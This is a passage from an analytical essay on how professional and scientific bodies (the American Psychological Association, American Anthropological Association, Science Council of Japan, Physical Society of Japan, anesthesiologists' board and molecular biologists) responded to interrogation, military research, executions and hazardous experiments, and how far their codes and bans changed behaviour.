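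The 2015 Hoffman Report found that officials of the American Psychological Association had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more. It did not find that they knew about the enhanced interrogation programme.

The investigators thought the association's main motive was to please the Pentagon. The Pentagon employed many psychologists, paid for research and had run a project that trained some psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which psychologists had long wanted to do. The association also wanted better publicity and more work for the profession. The investigators found many emails about influence and press coverage, but little discussion of what position would be ethical.

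Some of the critics' suspicions were wrong or unsupported. The important changes in the 2002 ethics code came before the September 2001 attacks, so nobody had made them to help interrogators. The association had plenty of contact with the CIA, but the investigators found no evidence that this influenced the task force. Psychiatric News overstated this finding when it reported that the association had colluded with CIA officials as well as the Pentagon. The investigators also did not find that the association had approved psychologists' involvement in order to give interrogators a legal excuse. Under the Justice Department's memos, an interrogator could cite his consultation with an expert to argue that he had not intended severe harm.

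### The ban and its effects

The association published the findings in July 2015 and ended Behnke's contract. Its chief executive and his deputy retired, and its communications director resigned.

On 7 August the Council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, according to *The Hoffman Report*, a collection of responses from the Society for Military Psychology, the association's military division. Larry James cast the only vote against. The policy covered supervising an interrogation, assisting with one or being in the room, but not ordinary police work.

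In December 2015 Pentagon officials told The New York Times that the general in charge of Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with prisoners because of the new rules. In January 2016 the Pentagon asked the association in a letter to consider several points about the ban. The withdrawal is unusually good evidence that a society's stand changed what a government did, since the officials themselves gave the rules as the reason.

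The ban was much harder to evade than the 2008 resolution because it prohibited an activity regardless of whether a prison was lawful. But the Pentagon had less to lose by 2015. President Obama had banned the harshest methods in 2009, and only about a hundred prisoners remained at Guantánamo. A ban in 2005 would have been a much harder test of the association's influence.

The 2015 policy also kept military psychologists from treating prisoners. In August 2018 the Council considered allowing treatment again, while keeping the ban on interrogations. Supporters thought prisoners should be able to see a psychologist if they asked for one. Opponents doubted that a prisoner could trust a psychologist who answered to the people holding him. The Council rejected the change.

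The ban is weak as a rule for individuals because it is association policy, and members can lose their membership only for breaking the ethics code. The association later added a clause to the code forbidding members from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but the clause does not mention interrogation.

### The military psychologists' answer

In October 2015, Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman published their main reply, in which they accused the investigators of leaving out "very restrictive" Pentagon guidelines that already governed interrogations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo when the task force met. If those guidelines were as strict as they say, it matters much less that the association's rules went no further than the Pentagon's. The association would have been supporting limits on abuse, which Banks says was his aim.

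The investigators, by contrast, said the Pentagon's guidance at the time was general and did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. A court or a historian could in principle settle this disagreement by reading the documents. In 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to look at the Pentagon policies again. Former chairs of its Ethics Committee objected to the apparent conflict of interest, since he would be reviewing his own work.

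The Society for Military Psychology also complained that the investigation, which cost almost $5 million, was inaccurate and incomplete, and that the association had made hasty changes based on it. The four psychologists asked to see Hoffman's interview notes, but the association refused. Another critic, Richard Kilburg, objected that the investigators had misreported interviews and assigned motives to people. This worry is reasonable, because "currying favour" describes a motive, and an official might cooperate closely with the Army because he admired its psychologists and thought they were preventing abuse.

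The rebuttal is strongest on the content of the Pentagon's rules and weaker on the association's conduct. Strict military guidelines would not explain why the ethics director let an Army psychologist review the association's statements in secret, or why he wrote messages for the supposedly independent chair of a task force. The members who voted in 2008 had a right to know about this, even if every interrogation at Guantánamo had been humane by then.

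The dispute has been in the courts since 2017. An Ohio judge dismissed the first defamation suit for lack of jurisdiction, according to The Psychology Times' *"Hoffman Report" Defamation Suit Continues in Washington, DC* (2018). The psychologists immediately sued again in Washington, and Banks, Dunivin and James later appealed the case. The defendants are Hoffman, his law firm and the association.

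The trial court in Washington dismissed the case under a local law meant to stop people from using expensive lawsuits to silence their critics. The psychologists argued that the city's legislature had no power to pass the law. In *Banks v. Hoffman*, decided in November 2025, the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals unanimously disagreed, though it called the question close. But on 15 May 2026, three of the court's judges reversed the dismissal for other reasons and sent the case back for discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

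The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), in a brief supporting the defendants, said the judges had concentrated on a March 2005 guidance document for military psychologists. The judges thought a reasonable juror could read the document as contradicting the investigators' claims. They left the trial court to decide whether the psychologists are public officials. If the court treats them as public officials, the psychologists must prove that the defendants knew a statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The Committee argued that an honest misreading of an ambiguous document does not prove this.

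The trial court must also consider whether the association republished the allegations in 2018 by linking to them online. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, warned that treating a link as republication would expose anyone who posts one to repeated lawsuits. In June 2026 the defendants were asking the full appeals court to rehear the case, and no court had yet ruled on whether the investigators were right. Eleven years after paying for an independent investigation of its own officials and publishing the result, the association was still defending that decision in court.

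## Do ethics codes and condemnations change what members do?

The psychologists' 2015 ban changed what the Pentagon did, but it gave their association no way to punish a member who ignored it. The American Anthropological Association has had the same problem. Since 1919 it has argued about anthropologists who spied, advised counterinsurgency programmes or went on patrol with soldiers. It first punished a critic of such work and later condemned the work itself, but it doesn't seem to have punished anyone for doing it.

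### The censure of Franz Boas

On 20 December 1919, the magazine The Nation printed a letter from Franz Boas, the most influential anthropologist in the United States. He accused four colleagues, whom he did not name, of spying in Central America during the First World War while claiming to do research. The Nation's *Anthropologists as Spies* quotes his claim that they had "prostituted science by using it as a cover".

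Ten days later the association censured Boas by 20 votes to 10, calling his claim "unjustified" and saying it did not represent the association's opinion. Three of the four spies voted for the censure. The association did not investigate whether Boas was right, and younger anthropologists could reasonably conclude that they would risk more by exposing a spy than by spying.

Members rescinded the censure of Boas in June 2005, 63 years after he died. Inside Higher Ed reported that the vote was overwhelming. The American Anthropological Association expressed its regret in the resolution, *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005). In the meantime, anthropologists had drawn opposite lessons from the affair. Leslie Spier concluded that the association should not judge its members' ethics at all, in a letter that Price reproduces in *The Shameful Business*. Others cited the censure as a reason to denounce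 any mixing of anthropology with espionage.

### Project Camelot

In 1964 the US Army asked a research office at American University in Washington to study what causes revolutions and how governments can prevent them. Rohde (2007), in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, describes the resulting Project Camelot as a multi-year, multi-million-dollar study. In April 1965 Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist and consultant to the project, tried to recruit scholars in Chile and hid the Army's role. A Norwegian sociologist who knew about Camelot exposed him. The Chilean press and left-wing senators were outraged, and US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara cancelled the project in July.

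American anthropologists did not organise their protest until that autumn, so it can't have done much to cause the cancellation. Rohde has since argued that a struggle between the State Department and the Pentagon over foreign policy mattered more than anything academics did.

The scandal hurt anthropologists who had nothing to do with it. Some could not get research visas for Latin America, and people there suspected other anthropologists of spying. This gave the association a motive for restraint that the chemists and microbiologists had lacked, because one anthropologist who lied about his sponsor could get his colleagues shut out of a whole country, whereas making poison gas did not make it harder for other chemists to work.

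The association asked Ralph Beals of the University of California, Los Angeles, to look into the problem. Members approved his statement on research ethics by 727 votes to 59. It said that anthropologists should disclose who was paying them and that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science". It focused mainly on anthropology's reputation and did not contain the word "harm".

Beals had also heard much about how the CIA recruited anthropologists and paid for fieldwork through foundations. One member of the executive board wanted Beals's background report to name the foundations that had served as cover, but the published version named none. An anthropologist offered money by one of them would have found little in the report to help them decide whether to take it.

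The American Anthropological Association found it easier to control its own journal than its members' conduct. In August 1968 *American Anthropologist* carried a full-page advertisement from the US Navy for an anthropologist to study enemy propaganda in Saigon. Members protested, and early the next year the association stopped taking advertisements for jobs whose results could not be published openly. A broader resolution against secret or classified research passed by only 1,077 to 941 in a postal vote.

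### The Thailand dispute

In April 1970 an antiwar student newspaper published extracts from papers stolen from the office of Michael Moerman, an anthropologist in Los Angeles. The extracts showed that Moerman and three other anthropologists had dealings with American agencies that ran or supported counterinsurgency work in Thailand. Eric Wolf, who chaired the association's ethics committee, helped write a telegram condemning such work, and the students read it out at a press conference. He also wrote to the four anthropologists asking for their accounts and promising to keep cases as anonymous as possible. The four men felt, understandably, that he had already judged them.

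The four denied doing anything secret. Moerman said he had advised the government's aid agency because American policy in Thailand was based on ignorance and he hoped to improve it. Charles Keyes, another specialist on Thailand named in the newspaper, had also tried to influence policy from the inside, but had concluded that officials tended to ignore scholars who disagreed with them.

The executive board was more troubled by the ethics committee's conduct. In The New York Review of Books, Wolf and a fellow committee member, Joseph Jorgensen, wrote that the board had reprimanded them for exceeding their instructions and told the committee to make recommendations only about its own future. Both resigned. A reply in the same magazine pointed out that the association's constitution did not allow the board to make the committee autonomous, as the committee had asked. The committee was therefore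 responsible for ethics but had no independent power to investigate anyone.

At the 1970 annual meeting, members demanded an inquiry into the work in Thailand. The board set one up under Margaret Mead, probably the best-known anthropologist in the world, but extended it to cover the ethics committee's conduct. Mead's committee cleared the consultants, arguing in its report that rural development had long been normal work for anthropologists and was now called counterinsurgency only because it was funded under that heading. It said the critics on the ethics committee had "acted hastily, unfairly, and unwisely".

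On 19 November 1971, about 700 people attended the New York meeting that considered the report. They rejected its three sections by 308 votes to 74, 243 to 57 and 214 to 14, as the debate ran past midnight and the audience shrank. During the debate, Wolf read from a military study on how to spot human targets in rice fields and said a member of the association had written it. He had confused the author with an archaeologist of the same name. The mistake may have swayed some people, but the margins were very large.

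Members had voted not to clear the four men, but the association never found that they had done wrong, and nobody lost membership. Earlier in 1971 members had adopted the *Principles of Professional Responsibility*, under which anthropologists were to put the interests of the people they studied first and were not to do secret research or write secret reports. James Faris, one of the radicals who had opposed Mead, recalled decades later that by the end of the 1970s hardly anyone considered it unethical to work for the Defense Department or the aid agency. In 1990 the association dropped the explicit ban on secret research.

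### The Human Terrain System

The question arose again in February 2007, when a team of five soldiers and civilians joined an American brigade in eastern Afghanistan. It was the first team in the Human Terrain System, an Army programme that placed social scientists with combat units to explain local society to their commanders. In *The Human Terrain System*, Sims gives an example of what team members might notice. In 2011, an Afghan man shouted at a programme member and British troops as they crossed a wheat field in Helmand. He said the soldiers had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies, and now they were walking all over the crop.

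On 31 October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) expressed its "disapproval" of the programme. It doubted that anthropologists working with troops could always tell people who they were, or that Afghans and Iraqis in a war zone could freely refuse to talk to them. It was also concerned that the anthropologists' duty to the people they studied might conflict with their duty to their unit, and that commanders might use their information to choose targets. The board feared that other anthropologists, and the people they worked with, would be in danger if the public associated the discipline with the US military.

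These objections would apply in any war. But the board also said the current war was "widely recognized as a denial of human rights", which made it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole statement as political.

The board acted before the commission it had appointed to study anthropologists' work with the military had reported. The commission's first report, dated 4 November, was milder than the board's position. In *AAA Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology with the US Security*, Goodman, Price and colleagues (2007) saw both opportunities and risks in such work and did not recommend that anthropologists avoid it. They had not studied the Human Terrain System in any depth. At the annual meeting a few weeks later, members voted to restore the 1971 language on secrecy, but the vote was non-binding (González, 2008, *‘Human terrain’*).

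In 2009 the commission reached a firmer conclusion about the Human Terrain System itself. Its report said that fieldwork directed by military missions, in a war and possibly under coercion, could "no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". It urged the association to make this clear to anthropologists looking for jobs. The commission still did not object to every kind of military work. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association*, the commission's chair, Robert Albro, suggested that anthropologists might cooperate productively with the military in other ways.

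### Did anthropologists stay away?

Ed Liebow, the association's executive director, told Inside Higher Ed in 2015 that the debate had convinced "a very large majority of our members" that the work was irresponsible. Few anthropologists joined the programme, and by 2009 only a handful of its several hundred staff had doctorates in anthropology.

It is hard to say how much of this the association caused. Many anthropologists opposed the Iraq war anyway and had grown up with stories about Camelot and Thailand. The job was also dangerous, and Inside Higher Ed reported that four social scientists were killed. The condemnation probably made it easier to refuse and more embarrassing to accept, but nobody seems to have measured its effect separately.

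The Army still found recruits. The programme kept growing after 2007, and one of its social scientists said that its recruitment office had a backlog of applicants. It hired people from political science, history and other fields, to whom the anthropologists' code did not apply. The Army seems to have used them in place of anthropologists, though the evidence is weaker than for the psychiatrists and psychologists at Guantánamo, because no official said that the Army had changed its hiring in response to the association.

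One of those recruits was Adam Silverman, a political scientist who served in Iraq and defended the programme in a 2009 essay. He wrote that his job was to tell commanders what local people wanted and how they would react, and to "at all times promote nonlethal options". His team also identified several archaeological sites while on patrol and saved one from development. If people like him had not joined, the brigade would still have been in Iraq but might have known less about the people it affected.

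This is a serious argument, and the association's rules about consent do not really answer it. Someone who cares mainly about Iraqi lives might accept an interview obtained without proper consent if it prevented a raid on the wrong house. But the argument holds only if commanders take the advice and nobody uses the same information to find people to attack. There is little evidence on either point. Silverman was describing his own work, and the foreword to Sims's book, which the Army War College published, notes that the programme lacked a strong empirical record. Moerman and Keyes had also hoped to do good from the inside in Thailand, and Keyes at least came to think he had failed.

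### Why the programme ended

The Human Terrain System ended on 30 September 2014, but the Army did not announce it. The news came out the following June, after a critic wrote to the Army and got a two-line email in reply, according to CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015). The Army said it ended the program because units in the field no longer needed the teams. American troops had left Iraq in 2011, and the combat mission in Afghanistan was about to end.

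The programme also had little support left. Vanden Brook (2015), in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, reported that it had cost at least $726 million and suffered from fraud and from racial and sexual harassment. Some officers complained that the programme took resources from more important work, according to CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015), which also mentions the anthropologists' bitter opposition.

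The troop withdrawals best explain why the programme ended, since it advised combat brigades and had little to do once they left. Mismanagement and cost probably explain why so few people in the Army tried to save it. There is less evidence of the association's influence. The programme ended seven years after the board's statement, and the Army did not mention ethics. At most, anthropologists made the programme more controversial and deprived it of the experts it had advertised.

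Sources disagree even about whether the Army's Human Terrain System (HTS) ended. In 2016 Vanden Brook, in *Army Set to Expand Program (HTS) it Claims it Killed*, cited a congressman, an unnamed defence official and Army documents to report that the programme was still running and might expand. Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, called this poor reporting and insisted that operations had stopped in September 2014. Both accounts could be partly right if the Army stopped sending teams to war but kept some of the work going under a new name.

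### Why the code had little force

Anthropologists do not need a licence, and the Army or a university can hire one who has never joined the association. The association also stopped judging complaints against individual members in the 1990s. Its rules generally left misconduct inquiries to universities and federal bodies, Inside Higher Ed reported in 2005. The board said in 2007 that work in the Human Terrain System was likely to break the ethics code, but nobody could bring a case to the association against a member who took the job.

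Many members objected to the association judging accusations against individuals. In 2000 the journalist Patrick Tierney accused prominent researchers of seriously harming the Yanomami, an indigenous people of Venezuela and Brazil. An association committee investigated and criticised both Tierney and the researchers. In 2005 members voted by 846 to 338 to withdraw the committee's report, according to Mann (2005). Only about a tenth of the membership voted on the report. In the same round of voting, members also cancelled the censure of Boas.

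Colleagues can punish one another without any formal procedure. Beals found in the 1960s that some universities refused to hire professors who had once worked with intelligence agencies. This penalty is unfair, because the accused gets no hearing and may have left intelligence work decades earlier. It can deter people who want an academic career, but not those who plan to stay with the military. Computer scientists, who don't need a licence either, are in much the same position.

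### The anesthesiologists and executions

In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that examines and certifies specialists rather than a scientific society, adopted a rule that any anesthesiologist who takes part in an execution by lethal injection may lose certification. Such a doctor would still have a state medical licence, but many hospitals require certification, so losing it could prevent the doctor from working in most operating theatres.

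The American Medical Association had opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980, and most anesthesiologists were already unwilling to take part before the 2010 rule. In February 2006, two anesthesiologists withdrew hours before they were due to attend the execution of Michael Morales in California, and the state called it off. That summer, after a federal judge ordered Missouri to involve an anesthesiologist, the state wrote to nearly 300 of them and found none willing. Because the 2010 rule added a penalty to an already strong norm, its own effect is difficult to isolate.

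States had also found other people to do the work. When the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's method of lethal injection in *Baze v. Rees* in 2008, the state used a phlebotomist, whose usual job is drawing blood, and an emergency medical technician to insert the needles. Executions continued at nearly the same rate after the rule. The United States carried out 46 in 2010 and 43 in each of the next two years. In Oklahoma in 2014, a paramedic and then a doctor struggled to find a usable vein in Clayton Lockett, who died 43 minutes after the execution began. An anesthesiologist might have done it better, so if a refusal by the most skilled people doesn't stop an execution, it can make the execution worse for the prisoner.

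The rule is difficult to enforce because many states keep the names of execution staff secret. The board does not seem to have publicly revoked anyone's certification under it. Legislatures and courts can also protect doctors from losing their licences. In 2009 North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that the state medical board could not discipline doctors for taking part in executions, because state law required a doctor to be present. Certification is harder for a state to protect, since it comes from a private national body. The threat of losing certification therefore probably deters anesthesiologists who also want to work in hospitals, but it doesn't apply to the paramedics, nurses and other doctors whom states can use instead.

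## What follows when scientists' bodies refuse military research altogether?

The anthropologists condemned one Army programme, and the American mathematicians voted in 1988 against helping one missile-defence project, but two scientists' bodies in Japan refused all military research. For decades Japanese researchers lost little funding as a result, because their own military had hardly any money to offer universities until 2015.

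The Japanese government set up the Science Council of Japan in 1949 to advise it and represent researchers in every field. The council is closer to a national academy than to a scientific society, although researchers once elected its members directly. The physicist Michiji Konuma, who was urging the council to keep its old position when he wrote, puts the number of registered voters at about 240,000 in December 1983 (小沼 2016, *軍事研究と日本物理学会、そして日本学術会議*). The elections ended in 1985, and since 2005 sitting members have chosen their successors.

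According to The Japan Times (2017), the council's 210 members represented about 840,000 researchers. Konuma thought this claim went too far. The number comes from a government statistic that includes company engineers and the Defence Ministry's weapons designers, who don't regard the council as theirs.

In April 1950 the council declared that it would never take part in scientific research for war. Its members had experienced such research during the war, when the state organised researchers into groups working on radio weapons, magnetic weapons, aviation fuel and jet propulsion, and anyone who objected risked being treated as a traitor. Kimoto says wartime research also included poison gas, biological weapons and human experiments.

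Japan had no armed forces when the council made this declaration. The government created a police reserve that August, after the Korean War broke out, and by 1954 the reserve had become the Self-Defense Forces. People who consider the declaration out of date can point to this change. Konuma answers that the council repeated the declaration in October 1967, when the Self-Defense Forces had existed for thirteen years.

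### The physicists cut their ties

The 1967 declaration followed a scandal over US Army funding. In September 1966 the Physical Society of Japan hosted an international conference on semiconductors in Kyoto, and a US Army research office paid $8,000 towards the American participants' flights and living costs. The organising committee arranged this without telling the society's officers and left the money out of the conference accounts. Newspapers reported the payment in May 1967, while the Vietnam War was escalating.

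Members demanded an extraordinary general meeting, which took place on 9 September. Members there passed three of four resolutions. In two of them, they declared that the payment was regrettable and that the organisers had acted wrongly. Under the third, the society would accept no aid from any armed forces, Japanese or foreign, and would not cooperate with them in any other way. Members rejected the fourth, which would have punished the people responsible.

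The society then took almost three years to decide what "cooperation" meant. It held hearings around the country and sent a questionnaire to every member. Under the resulting rules, physicists from military laboratories could pay their own dues, but the society refused dues paid with military money. A committee reviewed each talk these members proposed and rejected any that came from a military project. If military staff sat on the committee of a joint conference, they had to step down or the society withdrew.

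The society's oddest rule was that it would publish a paper thanking a military sponsor only if the author removed the acknowledgement. The rule didn't change the research or its funding, but it hid the sponsor from readers. In their 1967 statement, the American anthropologists had instead called on researchers to disclose their sponsors.

In January 1995 the society's president complained that decisions about joint events kept turning into heated arguments because nobody could draw a clear line. That July the governing committee relaxed the rules. Members at the meeting, including the next president, wanted more time to discuss the change, but absent members' postal votes carried it. From then on the society refused military money only for research on weapons themselves. It stopped checking acknowledgements and stopped printing the resolution at the front of its conference programmes.

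Konuma thought this weakened the resolution, although the society never formally repealed it. But the president's complaint had some merit. The ban on all cooperation required a committee of volunteers to rule on registration fees and the membership of foreign programme committees, even though it sounds simpler than a ban on weapons work. The effort also produced few visible results. Konuma recalled that nobody had brought a clearly military paper to the society's own meetings, either because the rule deterred people or because few Japanese physicists were doing such work.

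### The fund and the council's 2017 statement

In 2015 the Defence Ministry opened a fund for basic research that might one day have military uses. It seems to have anticipated academics' objections. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) lists the ministry's promises not to restrict publication, give researchers secret information, classify their results or let its programme officers interfere in the research.

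The council was divided over the fund, and in May 2016 it set up a committee to reconsider its old position, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Science Council divided over military research* (2016). The council's president, Takashi Onishi, thought basic research for self-defence should be acceptable. He was also president of a university that had won one of the first grants.

In its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its declarations of 1950 and 1967. It said that military research was in tension with academic freedom, and it objected that ministry staff, not outside experts, would monitor the progress of funded projects. It asked universities to review the ethics of such proposals and scientific societies to write guidelines for their fields, but it did not tell researchers to refuse the money.

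The committee had wanted all the council's members to vote on the text in April. Pacific Sentinel's *Science Council of Japan passes draft statement rejecting military research* (2017) reports that the executive board adopted it on 24 March instead, after someone warned that the issue could throw the general assembly into chaos. Avoiding the vote may have spared the council a bitter meeting, but nobody could later show how much support the statement had among members, let alone among the researchers they represented.

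### Did the statement keep universities away?

The table shows how many universities, including technical colleges and shared research institutes, applied to the fund. The budgets up to 2025 come from the Japanese Ministry of Defense's summary, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*.

| Year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 |
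| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 |
| 2019–2022 | 9.5–10.1 a year | about 10 a year | about 100 a year |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 28 | about 120 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 |

The university figures from 2023 onwards appear in 刁 (2026), *威逼利诱本国大学研究军事技术，日方意欲何为？*, a hostile report from a Chinese state news agency. However, the 2025 and 2026 figures match the Japanese government's.

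The statement can't have caused the largest fall in university applications, which came in 2016, before the statement was issued. Applications from companies and government institutes also fell by more than half that year. The fund was tiny, and only four of the 58 university applicants had succeeded in the first round. Some universities had also begun to forbid applications, perhaps with the 1950 declaration in mind.

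The 2017 round is better evidence for the council's influence. The budget rose eighteenfold, and the fund began offering much larger grants. Applications from companies and government institutes roughly quadrupled, from 21 to 82, while those from universities stayed flat. If university applications had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 90 instead of 22. The comparison is rough, since the larger grants may have suited companies better. But something was holding universities back, and in 2018 their applications nearly halved again.

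Hokkaido University won a grant in 2016 for research on reducing the drag on ships' hulls. It gave up the grant in 2018, before the project was due to end, and said it was respecting the council's statement. The statement probably worked mainly by giving administrators a reason to say no. It was not binding, and a researcher whose university allowed applications could ignore it.

The ministry did not have to leave the money unspent, because companies and government institutes took most of it.

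### The government turns on the council

In October 2020 the new prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, rejected six of the council's 105 nominees. Earlier prime ministers had treated these appointments as a formality. Suga said he had taken a broad view of what the council needed and complained that too many members came from a few universities. He would not explain why he had rejected any particular person.

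All six worked in the humanities, law or social sciences, and several had publicly opposed security laws passed under Suga's predecessor, Shinzo Abe. Many critics concluded that Suga was punishing dissent. Some also connected the refusal with the 2017 statement. An editorial in a regional newspaper, 信濃毎日新聞's *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), makes the same connection and says the statement led to open pressure from the government and the ruling party.

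The critics' first inference is plausible, because Suga's general complaint about balance does not explain why he chose these six. The connection with weapons research is weaker, because the refusal came three and a half years after the statement and none of the six was known for opposing the defence fund. The statement did become a target once the row started. The conservative columnist Sakurai wrote that month that the council had badly let down the government by rejecting military research for ever while enjoying a comfortable official position. Her objection deserves an answer, because a council that takes public money to advise a government, and also discourages universities from helping to defend the country, is in an awkward position if most citizens want the country defended. In an official survey, 74 per cent named national security as one of the Self-Defense Forces' purposes, though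 Konuma, who cited the survey, had argued that Japanese people like the forces mainly for their disaster relief.

In July 2022 the council wrote to the science minister that it was unrealistic to sort research into dual-use (having both military and civilian applications) and civilian, and then treat everything in one group alike. Several newspapers took this as acceptance of dual-use research. The council denied that it had changed its position. Strictly speaking it was right, because in its 2017 statement it had asked universities to review a project's purpose and had not listed forbidden technologies. Still, a university that wanted to apply could find more support for doing so in the letter than in the statement.

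In June 2025 parliament passed a law turning the council from a state body into a corporation. The government argued that this would make the council more independent, because the prime minister would no longer appoint its members. It also argued that a body with public funding needed more outside scrutiny. The council disagreed and had asked for fundamental changes to the bill. Under the law, the prime minister appoints the council's auditors and a committee that evaluates its work, and outsiders advise on the choice of members.

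Suga could not have rejected nominees under this law, so the government's argument has some merit. But during the debate the responsible minister, Manabu Sakai, told a parliamentary committee that the bill would allow the dismissal of members who kept making ideological or partisan claims. Coming from him, this is much better evidence for the critics than the timing of the law. It shows that he wanted to restrain political speech by members, but not that the government wrote the law because of the 2017 statement.

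The new corporation started work on 1 October 2026 with 229 members. *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, covered its first assembly. The new president, Kazuto Kato, promised to protect the council's independence and said that questions such as security needed ethical and social examination, informed by history, as well as scientific knowledge. Kato also called the treatment of the six nominees, whose terms had ended the day before, very regrettable and said they still deserved a convincing explanation. Kato's remarks, as the paper reported them, did not renew or withdraw the refusal of military research.

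### Why universities came back

University applications rose more than twentyfold between 2022 and 2026, even though the council's statement remained in place. The statement was no longer enough to hold applications down, whatever effect it had in 2018.

The change in the council's legal status explains little of this increase. The 2025 round closed on 21 May (防衛省, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について*, 2025), before parliament passed the law, and universities had already almost tripled their applications by then. The law may have encouraged some of the 2026 applicants.

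Money is the usual explanation. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) cites both financial pressure and geopolitical instability. National universities' core government grants have shrunk since 2004, and a weak yen has recently made imported equipment and materials more expensive. The regional newspaper's editorial compares this to starving out a besieged town. The shortage is real, but the cuts began eleven years before the fund opened, so they are poor evidence that the government intended to push universities into military research. The cuts also cannot explain by themselves why applications rose sharply in 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and worries about China probably made defence work more respectable.

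The fund's total budget was about the same in 2024 as in 2017, so it doesn't explain the recovery either. The fund's terms changed more. In 2025 the ministry began subsidizing researchers' own projects alongside the research it commissions, and in 2026 it opened the fund to medicine, according to *日本这盘棋，下得有点大* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 环球杂志. University awards rose from 20 to 30 in the 2026 round. Eleven of the 47 awards to all applicants were for medical research, so the new subject could account for the whole increase. Research on treating wounds and trauma is also easier to defend to a university ethics committee than research on improving radar.

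The defence ministry attributed the surge in applications to its own promotion of the fund, according to *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet 俄羅斯衛星通訊社 that relied on a Japanese news agency. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, went further and said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed (J-CAST ニュース, *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」*, 2026). He is probably right about the universities that applied, but the thirty awards went to only 19 institutions in a country with about 800 universities.

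University rules are the most direct link between the council and these figures. Shinshu University, for instance, had barred its researchers from applying because the military might use their results. It lifted the ban in November 2025 and won three awards in the next round, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The university said it had reviewed the applications strictly, but the editorial complained that it had not explained how. The council had asked for this kind of review in 2017, and a university could use it to approve a project as well as to stop one.

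Universities that still refuse to apply to the defence fund may contribute to defence research anyway. The government now searches other ministries' research programmes for work that could serve the military. A Cabinet Secretariat document, *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について（研究開発）*, lists 90 such projects for 2026 in energy, sensing and computing alone, worth about ¥130 billion, ten times the fund's budget. Avoiding civilian work that officials later find useful is much harder for researchers than turning down a Defence Ministry grant.

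### The Göttingen Eighteen

Scientists can also refuse as individuals. In early April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, whose government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its new army, described them as little more than a development of artillery. On 12 April eighteen leading nuclear scientists, most of them physicists, published a reply. They became known as the Göttingen Eighteen, and included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg. They explained that a single tactical weapon could destroy a small city, and declared that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons in any way. They said they would gladly continue to work on peaceful nuclear energy.

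Their pledge was much narrower than the Japanese declarations and easier to keep. No assembly had to approve it, and nobody had to decide whose conference fees were acceptable. The signatories included some of the people a German bomb programme would have needed most, so the government could not dismiss the statement. Adenauer met several of them within a week. Afterwards the government announced that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask them for help.

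But West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. The dispute was over whether its forces should be equipped to use American ones, and the government did not need German physicists for that. Parliament voted to equip them in March 1958. The Eighteen's statement helped start a large protest movement but did not stop the policy.

The German and Japanese physicists' societies have since jointly warned against any use of nuclear weapons, in the European Physical Society's *Declaration for the Future* (2025). A physicist funded by the Japanese Defence Ministry could still endorse that warning.

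## Can societies restrain hazardous research itself?

The Göttingen physicists refused to help make a weapon, but biologists have had to decide whether to do experiments that nobody intended as weapons. Such experiments might cause an epidemic if a microbe escaped, or might teach someone else how to cause one. Several times biologists have agreed to pause this research. These moratoria have usually come from academies or groups of individual scientists, and they worked best when funders backed them. The American Society for Microbiology, one of the largest societies in the life sciences, has more often worked to limit regulation.

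### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making "recombinant DNA". Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and he dropped the experiment.

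In 1973 scientists at a small research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA, and the academy chose Paul Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria the ability to make new toxins or resist new antibiotics, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers seem to have complied.

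The letter also called for an international meeting. It took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists.

Scientists at the Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with a system that matched containment to risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from minimal to high. At the lowest, researchers were to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they were to work behind airlocks and shower on leaving. Because random pieces of mammalian DNA might contain an unknown virus, researchers could put them only into specially weakened bacteria, in a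 laboratory with at least moderate containment. The statement also recommended that scientists postpone some experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

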